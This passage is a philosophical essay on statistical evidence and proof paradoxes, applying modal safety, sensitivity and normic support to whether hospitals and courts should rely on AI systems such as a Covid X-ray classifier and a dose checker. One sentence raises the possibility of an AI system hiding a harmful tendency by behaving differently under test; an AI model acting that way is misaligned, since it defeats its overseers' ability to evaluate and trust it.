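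Enoch and Spectre also doubt that anyone can say which worlds are close without first deciding who knows what. A bag snagging in a rubbish chute and a ticket winning a lottery both seem to need only a small physical change. If both possibilities are close, nobody knows that the bag has arrived, but if both are remote, ticket holders know that they have lost. If the rival bus company has much stricter safety rules, an accident involving one of its buses may also be a remote possibility. The verdict against Blue Bus would then be modally safe, although the evidence would still look suspicious.

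Another objection is that nobody could use the account. Ebert, Durbach and Smith argue that to apply it, a court would already have to know whether the defendant was innocent, because no world is closer than the actual one. In *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Fratantonio (2021) gives a version with a witness, Hally, who says she saw a blue bus. Hally is prone to colour hallucinations, but neither she nor the court knows this, so a mistake is much closer than anyone realises. In *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, Pritchard (2022) replies that the actual risk differs from the best assessment of it on the available information. A court that trusts Hally may be reasonable but unlucky. It can still try to make mistakes remote, for instance by asking for corroboration.

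That answers the charge of uselessness, but not the question in *Statistical Evidence* of why anyone at risk of wrongful conviction would prefer to have that risk measured by closeness. Someone who could defuse only one of Pritchard's bombs would save no more lives, on average, by choosing the lottery bomb. Pritchard cites psychological research in which people judge risk by closeness rather than probability. The research shows how people judge risk, but Pritchard accepts that some of those judgements are mistaken, as when drivers overestimate their control of a car.

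Pritchard's practical advice, to add a backup, is easier to accept. If a nuclear plant has only one safety system, disaster is close even when that system is very unlikely to fail. A second system that starts when the first one fails makes disaster more remote. A hospital could follow the same advice by having a pharmacist check unusual doses. However, an independent backup also makes disaster less probable, so anyone who cares only about probability would recommend it too.

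### The space above the shoulders

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses modal safety to argue that an accurate AI system may not deserve trust. The argument goes as follows:

- To trust a system is to treat its outputs as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry.
- It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
- So a system deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
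- Knowledge requires modal safety.
- A reliable system can give correct outputs that its users could not believe with modal safety.
- So reliability is not enough for trust.

Vandenburgh supports the claim about reliable systems with an example based on research by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use that difference. It does excellently on the hospital's tests and might do reasonably well in practice. But when it correctly detects Covid, its answer depends partly on how the patient was standing. The model might have given the same answer for a healthy patient who stood the same way.

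DeGrave and colleagues looked for such mistakes using tools that estimate which parts of an image most affected the model's answer. They also made new images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on these. A high score on ordinary test images would not have revealed the problem, because the background features and the disease appeared together in those images.

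Vandenburgh does not conclude that a model must ignore everything irrelevant. Suppose a program has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5. If *x* is 0, then *z* is 0, and if *x* is 1, then *z* is either 1 or 1.3. The program is therefore always right, although a tool that explains its answers could correctly report that *y* affected the calculation. In the same way, a heat map that highlights a patient's shoulders is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the diagnosis could easily have been wrong.

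A possible mistake counts against a system only if it could easily have happened. Suppose a detector confuses SARS, another lung disease, with Covid. In a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, its Covid diagnoses can be modally safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh treats deliberate attacks in the same way. Researchers can make an image classifier change its answer by altering a single pixel, but this undermines knowledge only where someone is likely enough to try it. Similarly, a mule painted to look like a zebra can fool people, but they still know that the animal they are looking at is a zebra when they see a real one at an ordinary zoo.

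This restriction is sensible, but it fits poorly with what Vandenburgh says about shortcuts. He describes a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers partly by whether the picture shows water, and says it could be very reliable in the real world yet fail modal safety, because it would classify a warbler over water as a gull. But if warblers almost never appear over water where people use the model, that mistake is as unlikely as a SARS patient in a hospital without SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if it is probable enough given the model's output. If nothing else makes a possibility close, neither the shortcut nor a lottery ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning counts against modal safety, which would then amount to a low probability of error in the local setting. If something else can make a possibility close, Vandenburgh needs to say what it is, and why it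 applies to warblers over water but not to single-pixel attacks.

### Does trust require knowledge?

The most debatable premise in Vandenburgh's argument is that people should believe only what they know. He defends it with Blue Bus, where a court may not stop investigating or punish the company on the basis of its market share. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they can end an inquiry or act on its result. Vandenburgh also argues that nobody should trust a person who says things they know to be true 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. But this person lies in one statement out of ten, and it is hard to tell how much of our distrust would carry over to a dose checker that is wrong once in 500 orders and isn't lying.

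Enoch and colleagues give a thought experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. Parents must choose the legal system under which their children will live. In System A, courts convict only when they know, or think they know, that the defendant is guilty. System B does worse by such standards but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose System B, and regard the preference for System A as a fetish.

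Suppose the hospital has a similar choice between two dose checkers. One works through each order as a pharmacist would and gets 1% of them wrong. The other uses a shortcut that holds at this hospital and gets 0.1% wrong there. If nothing else differs, patients have good reason to prefer the second. A doctor can use it without believing any of its answers outright. The doctor can consider an answer very probably right and act on it after weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a delay. Vandenburgh's account allows this, since he defines trust so that someone who treats an output as one factor among several is not trusting the system. His argument may therefore be sound for trust without showing anything about whether the doctor should rely on the checker.

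If a doctor can check a dose in a minute, a 99.9% probability that it is correct is a poor reason not to, at least for a drug that could kill. Thomson's speaker should look in the icebox for the same reason. The stakes and how easy it is to check explain both cases, and a doctor can weigh these without asking whether the system's answer amounts to knowledge. Such cases therefore support the knowledge requirement less than they seem to.

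The X-ray case matters even to someone who rejects the knowledge requirement. If a hospital learns that its Covid detector uses the space above the shoulders, it has reason to expect worse results with a different X-ray machine or a new way of positioning patients. Knowing the shortcut helps the hospital judge where the measured accuracy will hold. Similarly, patients should prefer the dose checker with an error rate of 0.1% only as long as its shortcut keeps working.

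### Would the test record have looked different?

Enoch and colleagues ask about verdicts on past events, not about AI systems. Their question is easy to extend to a claim about a deployment, though they don't propose doing so. The extended question is whether the test record would have looked different if this deployment had been going to fail.

Let a serious failure be a fatal error. The hospital found none in 10,000 test orders, and it expects 100,000 orders in the coming year. Suppose that the system has a hidden defect that causes a fatal error on a proportion *p* of orders, in the tests as in use, and that these errors are independent of one another. The chance that the tests would have shown no fatal errors is

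(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

and the chance of at least one during the year is 1 − (1 − *p*) raised to the power of 100,000. For three possible defects, the results are:

| Rate of fatal errors | Chance of none in 10,000 tests | Chance of at least one in 100,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.005% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 37% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | about 63% |

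If the system had the most common defect, the tests would almost certainly have included a fatal error, so the record is sensitive to that defect. The record is not sensitive to the rarest defect, which would more likely than not kill someone during the year but would have left the test record just as clean about nine times out of ten. Even a defect that would cause around ten deaths in the year would have had better than a one-in-three chance of producing no fatal error in the tests.

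As with Pardo's chemist, which of these defects the managers should imagine depends on how the deployment would have come to fail. Developers repair the defects that tests reveal, and a hospital would not deploy a system that had just made ten fatal errors in testing. If a system that reaches deployment does fail, the cause will probably be a rare defect or something the tests left out. In either case, the test record would most likely have looked the same.

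This doesn't yet show that the managers are wrong to go ahead. The belief that the rubbish bag has reached the basement is insensitive too, and people are happy to rely on it. Perhaps a fatal defect is as remote a possibility as a snag in the chute. But Enoch and Spectre describe a problem with dropping many bags. If a snag is a remote possibility for each bag, it remains remote however many bags are dropped, so the belief that every bag arrived would seem to be modally safe. Yet with enough bags, that belief is very probably false. Similarly, even if the system's answer to each of the managers' 100,000 orders were modally safe, they could not conclude that a year without a serious failure was likely.

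Using the two conditions together is more promising. *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos 2022) argues that modal safety and sensitivity support each other, and connects both with severe testing, the idea that a test supports a claim to the extent that it would have exposed an error if there had been one. On this view, a belief is warranted only if the evidence rules out the relevant ways it could be wrong. The managers could list the failures that could easily happen at their hospital, then check whether the tests would have exposed each one. A misplaced decimal point in a child's order would surely be on the list. Only 200 of the test orders were for children, so if a defect produced a fatal answer on one child's order in 1,000, the tests would have had about an 82% chance of missing it.

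## Normality: whether an error would need explaining

Schmidt and colleagues wanted an account of individualized evidence that treats accurate and misleading testimony alike. They took one from Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), which compares two ways of being wrong. If ticket 72 wins a 100-ticket lottery, its owner may be amazed, but nobody looks for a special reason, since one ticket had to win. If someone sees what looks like a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, there has to be a reason, such as a dog disguised as a sheep or a trick of the light.

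### Normal and merely likely

On Smith's definition, evidence normically supports a claim if the claim being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than the claim being true given the evidence. A situation is more normal in this sense when it needs less explanation, even if it isn't more frequent. In one of Smith's examples, Tim can normally be home by six even if he is often late, provided that each late arrival has its own cause, such as a breakdown or a long meeting.

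In Prison Yard, suppose the prosecutor charges a prisoner who is innocent. The 99% figure is still correct, and nothing further needs explaining, because one prisoner stayed out of the attack and the prosecutor charged that one. Now suppose a video clearly shows the prisoner hitting the guard. If the prisoner is still innocent, something must explain the video, perhaps that an employee tampered with it. The video therefore normically supports guilt and the statistic does not, even if videos like this mislead more than 1% of the time.

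A court can apply this test without already knowing who is guilty, which is an advantage over sensitivity. The result also doesn't depend on what a particular judge finds surprising. A prejudiced judge might see nothing odd in a woman giving false testimony, so Schmidt and colleagues ask whether demanding an explanation would be appropriate, regardless of whether anyone demands one.

Evidence can also give a claim normic support without making it highly probable. Smith notes that so many things can interfere with an eyewitness's report that some interference may be quite likely, even though any particular mistake would need explaining. Similarly, if a laboratory result depends on 100 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of a malfunction that would spoil it, a malfunction would explain any wrong result, but the chance that all 100 steps work is only about 37%. For this reason, Smith suggests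 that courts could require normic support in addition to a high probability.

On this account, evidence doesn't become a bare statistic just because it has a known error rate. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.*, a Michigan court held the rental company responsible for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, when 90% of such trucks belonged to Hertz. Commentators often cite the case as one where a statistic was enough. Smith replies that a Hertz logo on someone else's truck would need explaining, even after somebody has counted how often that happens. In the same way, a published accuracy figure doesn't by itself turn an AI system's answers into bare statistics.

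### One known mistake

If the same evidence normically supports each of two claims, it also normically supports both together, which is not true of high probability. Smith accepts that it is normal, though perhaps unlikely, for a carefully researched book to contain no mistakes. Likewise, if the evidence normically supports each of the 100,000 answers that the hospital's dose checker will give next year, it also normically supports the claim that all of them will be right. With an error rate of 0.2%, that claim is almost certainly false. The managers would be reckless to rely on it, so for a deployment claim they need the probability, whatever they think of normality.

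Littlejohn and Dutant raise a related problem in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*. A patient reads out a long series of clear letters at an eye exam, and the doctor then reports exactly one mistake. Before the report, the patient had normic support for each belief about a letter. Afterwards there is also normic support for the claim that one of those beliefs is wrong, since a false report from the doctor would need explaining. The beliefs and the doctor's claim can't all be true, so the patient must have lost support for something. If the patient lost support only for the misread letter, then whether a belief is justified depends on a fact the patient can't detect, which is what the account was supposed to avoid. If the patient lost support for every letter, then one mistake has undermined even the correct beliefs.

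They then move the example to a court. An informant tells a judge that exactly one of the people the judge convicted over years of trials was innocent. If every conviction loses its normic support, the judge is in the same position towards each prisoner as the court in Prison Yard, despite the witness testimony at the trials. Yet releasing all the prisoners looks like an overreaction.

The same problem would arise for hospitals. Suppose one hospital expects 0.2% of its dose checker's answers to be wrong. Another learns from an audit that exactly one of its checker's 100,000 answers last year was wrong, but not which one. If the audit removes support from every answer, the second hospital has less reason than the first to believe any particular answer. This is hard to accept, because the second hospital's answers are far more likely to be right.

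A defender of normic support could count only the evidence relevant to each answer and ignore the audit. But then having support for each of several claims would no longer guarantee support for all of them together, and Littlejohn and Dutant point out that the defender would have to give up most of Smith's logic of justification. They prefer to make normality a condition on knowledge. On one option they give, a belief is justified if it is sufficiently probable that the believer is in a position to know it. The audited hospital could then believe each answer, because one error in 100,000 hardly affects that probability.

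### Matching by chance

If a DNA database match is all that connects a person to a crime, the match could be a coincidence. Smith concludes that a conviction based on such a match alone would probably fail the normic standard. Some courts have convicted on little more, and Smith leaves open whether this conflict is a reason to criticise the convictions or to doubt the standard.

Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if DNA matches fail, virtually nothing else that courts use can pass. For example, when a witness picks out a stranger, the stranger may just look like the real culprit, and a chance resemblance seems to need no more explaining than a chance DNA match. Smith responds in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* by working out what the account predicts for DNA, fingerprints and eyewitness identifications.

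Schmidt and colleagues try to defend the use of DNA evidence while keeping the normality account. They compare two American cases involving software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses 137 items of information from a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how often people with such features reoffend. Loomis objected that he had a right to an individualized sentence. Justice Bradley conceded that the program compares a person with a similar group and does not predict what that individual will do, but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information.

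Schmidt and colleagues classify Loomis's score as bare statistical evidence. If he had never offended again, he would simply have been one of the people with high scores who don't reoffend. Schmidt and colleagues contrast the score with a mother's testimony that her son has been in a downward spiral for years, taking harder drugs and getting into more and more trouble with the law. If the son suddenly stopped, people would reasonably ask what had happened, and might learn that he had found religion or a stable relationship.

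In *People v. Chubbs*, police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a 1977 murder after DNA from the scene matched his profile in a database. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues assume that, before the DNA evidence, each of the roughly 800,000 Black men in California in 1977 was equally likely to be the source. Dividing 1.62 quintillion by 800,000 gives odds of about two trillion to one that Chubbs was the source. Schmidt and colleagues describe the case as a conviction based on this evidence, but Chubbs pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether the number was enough.

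They argue that the match is a fact to be explained as well as a premise about odds, and that the best explanation is that Chubbs left the DNA. If he did, one chain of events accounts for both the trace and the profile in the database. If he didn't, two unconnected chains, one from an unknown killer and one from Chubbs, led to matching profiles by an enormous coincidence. They argue that when a claim is the best explanation of the evidence, it is less normal for the evidence to exist if the claim is false than if it is true, so the claim has normic support.

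Although both programs use statistics, the cases differ in whether the fact in dispute would explain the evidence. In *Chubbs*, the profiles would match because he left the DNA. In *Loomis*, a future crime would not explain the score, which COMPAS calculated from facts about his past and about other people. The mother's testimony also concerns the future, but it describes something happening to her son that would lead him to offend. COMPAS might receive some of the same facts, such as a series of arrests, but it uses them only to place him in a group.

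This defence works only when the probabilities are extreme. Schmidt and colleagues say that a match with a 95% probability of being genuine would not be individualized, because a coincidence would then be no great surprise. But such a match involves the same choice between one chain of events and two, so the size of the probability seems to make the difference. They reply that probabilities can affect which explanation is best, but that there is more to an explanation than probabilities. A lottery with two trillion tickets has equally extreme odds, but a ticket's losing does not explain those odds. They also disagree with Smith about a woman who wins a 100-ticket lottery fifty years in a row. Smith attributes the suspicion that someone rigged it to a human bias about patterns, while they think the suspicion is justified, and most people would surely agree with them.

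Their argument also assumes that TrueAllele was right. The laboratory that first analysed the trace put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000 for a Black person. On the same assumptions, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by chance, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be just over 1%, which is too low to support an inference to the best explanation. The company that owns TrueAllele keeps its code secret, as Schmidt and colleagues note, so a defendant can't check why the two figures are so far apart. Access to such information may matter to the account itself. According to *Di Bello on Smith's Solution to the Proof Paradoxes*, Di Bello proposes a version of normic support that depends on access to undercutting defeaters, which are facts that would break the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

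### Must something have gone wrong?

The test for an AI system's answer is whether an error would mean that something had gone wrong, or only that such systems sometimes err.

If a pocket calculator showed anything but 408 for 17 × 24, its owner would suspect a faulty chip or a mistyped digit. Some calculators show 0.9999999 after dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying by 3, but a manual can list built-in limits like this.

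Nobody can write such a list for an image classifier. Its developers adjust it until it labels most of their examples correctly, and accept that it will get some pictures wrong. When it labels a husky as a wolf, every part may be working as intended. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug. It also warns that treating errors as inevitable can shift responsibility away from the people who built the system. The warning is fair, but a developer can be to blame for releasing a system even when its errors are normal.

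A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random, favoring the more probable candidates. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Such an error needs no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket does. But if a leading model named the wrong capital of France, its users would wonder whether someone had tampered with its instructions. Whether an error would need explaining depends on the kind of question as well as on the system.

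### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that whether people should believe a system depends on more than how many errors it makes. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the mistake radically wrong. For example, small deliberate changes to a photograph of a panda led a classifier to label it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors can also happen by accident, and researchers have collected ordinary photographs that produce them.

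Rathkopf and Heinrichs's argument uses a character invented by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger sorts pictures of cubes from other pictures and is nearly always right, but once in a while he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks this should shake our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs agree, and explain that people rarely need to think about it because humans make similar kinds of mistakes. Anyone who hears a person's success rate therefore already has a rough idea of what the failures are like, which they lack when the success rate is a machine's.

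One possible reply is that strange errors, such as a model mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle (an example Vandenburgh mentions), matter only because of how likely they are. Vandenburgh expects a similar reply from reliabilists, who judge a belief by how often the process behind it produces true ones. They may dismiss worries about strange errors as long as the system stays accurate in real use. Vandenburgh disagrees because he thinks trust requires knowledge. But for a doctor who wants to know only whether tonight's answer is right, the reliabilists seem correct. If two systems are wrong equally often on orders like this one, their answers are equally likely to be right, however peculiar one system's mistakes are. The nature of the errors matters to other decisions. A radical error may do more harm or reveal a shortcut like the Covid detector's, and one with an undetectable trigger is harder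 to guard against.

Normality may account for some of the remaining unease about Roger. If a real person called a cube a hippopotamus, we would look for an explanation, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that we would suspect a psychiatric disorder. A classifier can make the same error while working properly. A person's word that something is a cube can therefore have normic support that a classifier's label lacks, even if both are right equally often. That doesn't mean a hospital should choose the person. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider allowing only systems whose errors stay within some limit of strangeness, but concede that this could mean replacing accurate systems with less accurate ones. Testers also couldn't be sure that a system met the limit, only that they hadn't yet seen an error beyond it.

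### Every failure has a cause

An engineer may object that every software error has a cause. Given the same input, settings and random numbers, a program will normally repeat a wrong answer, and with enough effort someone can trace how the program reached it. If an error needs explaining whenever it has a cause, every AI output has normic support and the test excludes nothing.

Smith's definition depends on whether an error would require more explanation than a correct result. In a lottery, the movements of the balls explain a win and a loss equally well, and a classifier's ordinary workings may likewise explain both its correct labels and its wrong ones. An error needs more explanation when something interfered, such as a scratched lens or a corrupted file. An error can also be harder to explain without needing more explanation in this sense. A team of engineers might take six months to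 work out why a classifier mislabelled one photograph, even if the only reason was that the photograph resembled many wolves.

Engineers also investigate failures to prevent the next one. After a fatal overdose, a hospital should demand an explanation even if its dose checker was known to make such errors occasionally. Schmidt and colleagues define an abnormal combination of facts as one that would appropriately require further explanation. Under that wording, an answer would have more support the more harm it could do if wrong. The definition should therefore count only demands for explanation that arise from how the system normally works, not from how much is at stake.

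The test therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as working normally. That judgement is easy for a calculator, but a language model's developers may disagree about whether a given false answer is a defect or just the sort of thing the model does.

### A record as evidence of character

Statistics themselves sometimes seem to provide normic support. Michael Blome-Tillmann gives a version of Gatecrasher in which anti-bullfighting activists claim responsibility for gatecrashing a bullfight. Luis, a 22-year-old politics student, was in the crowd, and 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting. If he paid to get in, his wanting to be there seems to need explaining. Yet it would be wrong to find against him because of what other people his age think.

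Silva's answer in *Legal Standards of Proof* depends on what the statistics show about the individual. Silva has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times and knows that she almost always does. If she left it unlocked today, there would be a reason, such as being in a hurry or pressing the wrong button. Those thousands of occasions are a statistic, but they are evidence of her own habit, whereas the figures about students don't establish that Luis has any tendency to gatecrash.

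Silva calls what they reveal a goal-directed disposition. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, and it is goal-directed if having it is part of being a good, properly working thing of that kind. A good heart, for example, pumps blood. Hearts also make a whooshing sound, but that is a by-product, and a heart that pumped silently would not be defective. Similarly, a lottery machine that draws number 12 is working properly, however unlikely that number was. The mother's disposition counts because a properly working agent tends to do what she has decided to do, and she regularly decides to lock the car. Silva proposes that a court needs normic support that comes from knowledge of such a disposition. Eyewitnesses and video cameras can provide it too, since people are disposed to recognise what they see and cameras are disposed to record events accurately.

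Silva draws on the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler caught on the last of eight trips. The trial court estimated how much he had carried on the other seven from figures for similar smugglers, but the appeals court rejected those figures because they were not specific to him. Silva takes up a suggestion that evidence of Shonubi's own past behaviour would have been specific to him. A dose checker's test record is likewise specific to that system, because it describes the system's own behaviour.

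The hospital's 10,000 tests therefore seem comparable to the mother's thousands of locked doors. The system's purpose is to check doses, and a program that guessed would almost never get 9,980 answers right, so the best explanation of the record seems to be that the system is disposed to check doses correctly. If so, an error tonight would need explaining.

The record alone can't establish that an error would need explaining. The program that approves every order unread could have earned the same score. It is disposed to approve, and its being right is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps. Language models raise a subtler version of the problem. Developers first train them to predict text, and often then to produce answers that people rate highly. To the extent that true answers are a by-product of producing probable or pleasing ones, a false answer isn't a malfunction. Developers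 also train models for accuracy where they can check the answers, so the comparison with a toaster may fit arithmetic better than medical advice.

Even a genuine disposition to check doses may work only 99.8% of the time. A basketball player with a real talent for free throws still misses some, and not every miss has an explanation. To find out which sort of disposition the system has, the hospital should examine the 20 errors, 12 of which were on children's orders. Suppose its engineers find that all 20 came from orders with no recorded weight, and that the system made no errors when a weight was present. An error on an order with a weight would then need explaining, and the doctor could check whether tonight's order includes one. If the 20 orders look just like thousands that the system got right, the record gives the doctor little more than an error rate.

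A disposition can also be present without showing itself. In Silva's example, a fragile glass wrapped in protective packaging does not break when struck. A harmful tendency in an AI system might stay hidden in the same way, for instance if the system behaves differently under test. Test results also may not carry over when the system changes. Silva's mother is the same person whichever car she drives, but if the developer replaces the model behind the dose checker in March, the 10,000 tests describe the old model. The hospital can apply them to the new model only if it has reason to think that the new model has the same disposition.

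## The case for relying on probability alone

Besides making a claim probable, evidence can have other properties, such as causal connection, sensitivity, modal safety and normic support. But a patient who receives the wrong dose is no better off if the evidence for that dose was sensitive, or if the mistake called for an explanation. If these properties don't lower the probability of error, it is hard to see why a hospital should pay for them.

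### The price of a mistake

The expected harm of relying on an answer is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Suppose that every wrong answer from the hospital's dose checker would lead to a wrong dose unless somebody caught it. Each missed error costs 2,000 units on average, in whatever unit the hospital uses to compare injuries with staff time. Having a pharmacist check an answer costs 5 units and, for now, catches every error. If *p* is the probability of error, an unchecked answer costs 2,000*p* on average, so the check is worth its price when

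2,000p > 5, or p > 0.25%

The system's error rate of 0.2% is just under this threshold. The average loss from an unchecked answer is 4 units, so the doctor should accept the answer and leave the pharmacist free for other work.

The threshold depends on the stakes and on how reliably the check catches errors. If a mistake with a chemotherapy drug costs 200,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, and an error rate of 0.2% is 80 times too high. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of errors, the threshold in the original example rises to about 0.31%. People who care only about probability and cost can therefore set very strict standards, but they never require a particular kind of evidence for its own sake.

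The managers can do the same calculation for a year's 100,000 orders. Suppose that the hospital's staff, working without the system, get 0.5% of orders wrong:

| Policy | Expected errors reaching patients | Cost of errors | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 200 | 400,000 | 0 |
| System, with every answer checked | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Staff without the system | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

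If the managers refused the system because its record was only statistical, their scruple would cost 300 extra errors a year.

On this view the managers don't need a deployment claim. If any wrong dose counts as a serious failure, they can be almost certain that the system will fail during the year and still be right to use it, because the alternative fails more often. The expected number of errors doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent of one another, but the total harm may. If a faulty update caused all 200 errors in one night, the wards might be unable to treat everyone, and the harm would be greater than if the errors were spread over a year.

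The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton posted a popular version of the argument on Twitter in 2020. He asked people to imagine they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Would they want the AI surgeon to be illegal? Blunt, in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, replies that the AI surgeon's success might depend on how closely a tumour resembles those in its training data, so someone with an unusual tumour might do better with the human. This is a good reply to Hinton's example, but it isn't an objection to relying on probability, because the patient with the unusual tumour still needs a success rate, only a more relevant one.

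### Reliable processes

Process reliabilism, developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the theory of justification closest to this argument. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, suggest that people who use machine learning generally accept this theory without realising it. They borrow an example in which a novice and an expert both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert can't explain how they recognised the bird. A well-trained image classifier can't provide an explanation either, but it may be right more often than the expert.

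Doctors have long relied on processes that they don't fully understand. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine London's 2019 comparison of AI systems to medicines. Nobody knows exactly why many drugs work, but randomised trials show that they do, and hospitals could accept opaque AI systems on similar terms. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a breast screening trial in which 80,033 women were randomly assigned to have their scans examined either by two human readers or by one human reader with an AI system. In the initial results, the two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and staff in the AI group had much less work.

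This is the right kind of evidence for the expected-cost argument, because the trial compared the AI system with what the clinic would otherwise have done. The trial doesn't show that the AI system would do as well without the human reader.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time, even if nobody has looked inside it. Durán understands reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs across a suitable range of cases, not merely a good track record. Evidence of this propensity can come from technical tests, the algorithm's fit with established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other researchers. Durán compares this with how scientists come to trust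 a microscope, although Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to trust in instruments or experts.

Durán warns against relying on track records, using the example of a face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used over 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The classifier scored 0.954 at telling the two groups apart. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score wasn't just a result of memorising the photographs. Durán nevertheless holds that the classifier doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate it is. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier has no connection with any accepted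 theory of it.

Someone who cares only about probability can reject the classifier too. Its score is the area under the curve, which is the probability that it will rank a randomly chosen person from the criminal group above a randomly chosen person from the other. Durán misreads the score as meaning that about 95% of the labels were right. Even a classifier that labeled 95% of each group correctly would usually be wrong when it flagged someone, just as the witness who reports a blue cab is usually wrong where blue cabs are rare. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of whom had convictions, about 84% of the people it flagged would have none. The lack of any plausible link between faces and crime is also a reason to expect worse results on new photographs.

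If Durán's indicators matter only as evidence of how often an algorithm will be right, computational reliabilism supports the expected-cost argument. But Durán's phrase "however accurate" implies that they also matter for some other reason, and Durán then has to explain why an algorithm with a real and lasting propensity to be right should fail a test of reliability. Durán also does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so a hospital could not use them to choose between a well-documented checker and a more accurate one.

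### When refusing statistics has victims

The proof paradox makes it easy to sympathise with the defendant, but Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, looks at the people who lose when a court refuses to rely on bare statistics. Some were British labourers with mesothelioma, a disease caused by asbestos. Each had worked for several employers, all of whom had negligently exposed him to the dust. A medical theory popular at the time held that a single fibre could cause the disease. On that theory, one employer was to blame, but nobody could find out which, so every claim would have failed under the usual test of causation.

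In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) and later cases, the courts made an exception that let a worker recover full compensation from any employer who had materially increased the risk. The employers could then divide the cost among themselves. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought any such injustice was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

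The other group was women who developed cancer because their mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. Some thirty years later, they couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' tablets. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court let them collect compensation from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Ross argues that this comes close to making each company pay for the harm it caused. If a company sold 65% of the tablets and there are 1,000 victims, it made the tablets that harmed about 650 of them, and it pays 65% of the total compensation.

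Ross uses these cases to question the usual verdict on Blue Bus. But they differ from it in two ways. First, if a court found against the company with 65% of the buses after every unexplained accident, that company would pay for all of them and its rival for none. Second, all the drug companies and employers had been negligent, whereas a bus company whose vehicle wasn't there may have done nothing wrong. The cases are therefore better support for dividing costs by probability than for holding the most likely culprit responsible for everything. But Ross is right that refusing to act on statistics is also a decision that harms people, such as the hospital patients who would suffer the 300 extra errors.

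### Knowledge as a fetish

Enoch, Fisher and Spectre return to the example of parents choosing a legal system for their children in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, and use it to charge that legal epistemology fetishizes knowledge. They argue that the parents shouldn't accept even one extra false conviction so that more of the courts' findings count as knowledge.

Defenders of knowledge can reply that the extra mistakes would be wrongful acquittals, which are less bad than wrongful convictions. Enoch and colleagues respond that a criminal justice system causes great suffering and costs a lot of money, so it must protect something very important to be worth having. If it prevents murders and rapes, the reply amounts to accepting more of them for the sake of knowledge. They also ask why anyone willing to accept that should stop at knowledge, since a court could set a higher standard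 and insist on knowing that it knows. Defenders of knowledge need to explain why knowledge is worth extra mistakes if meeting this higher standard is not.

Even if the charge is right, courts that make fewer mistakes when they seek knowledge should seek it for that reason, just as a lecturer may have good reason to be entertaining because students learn more when they are awake. Enoch and colleagues extend the argument to every purely epistemic status, which would include modal safety and normic support. They concede that such a status could still break a tie between equally accurate systems, or be worth some money.

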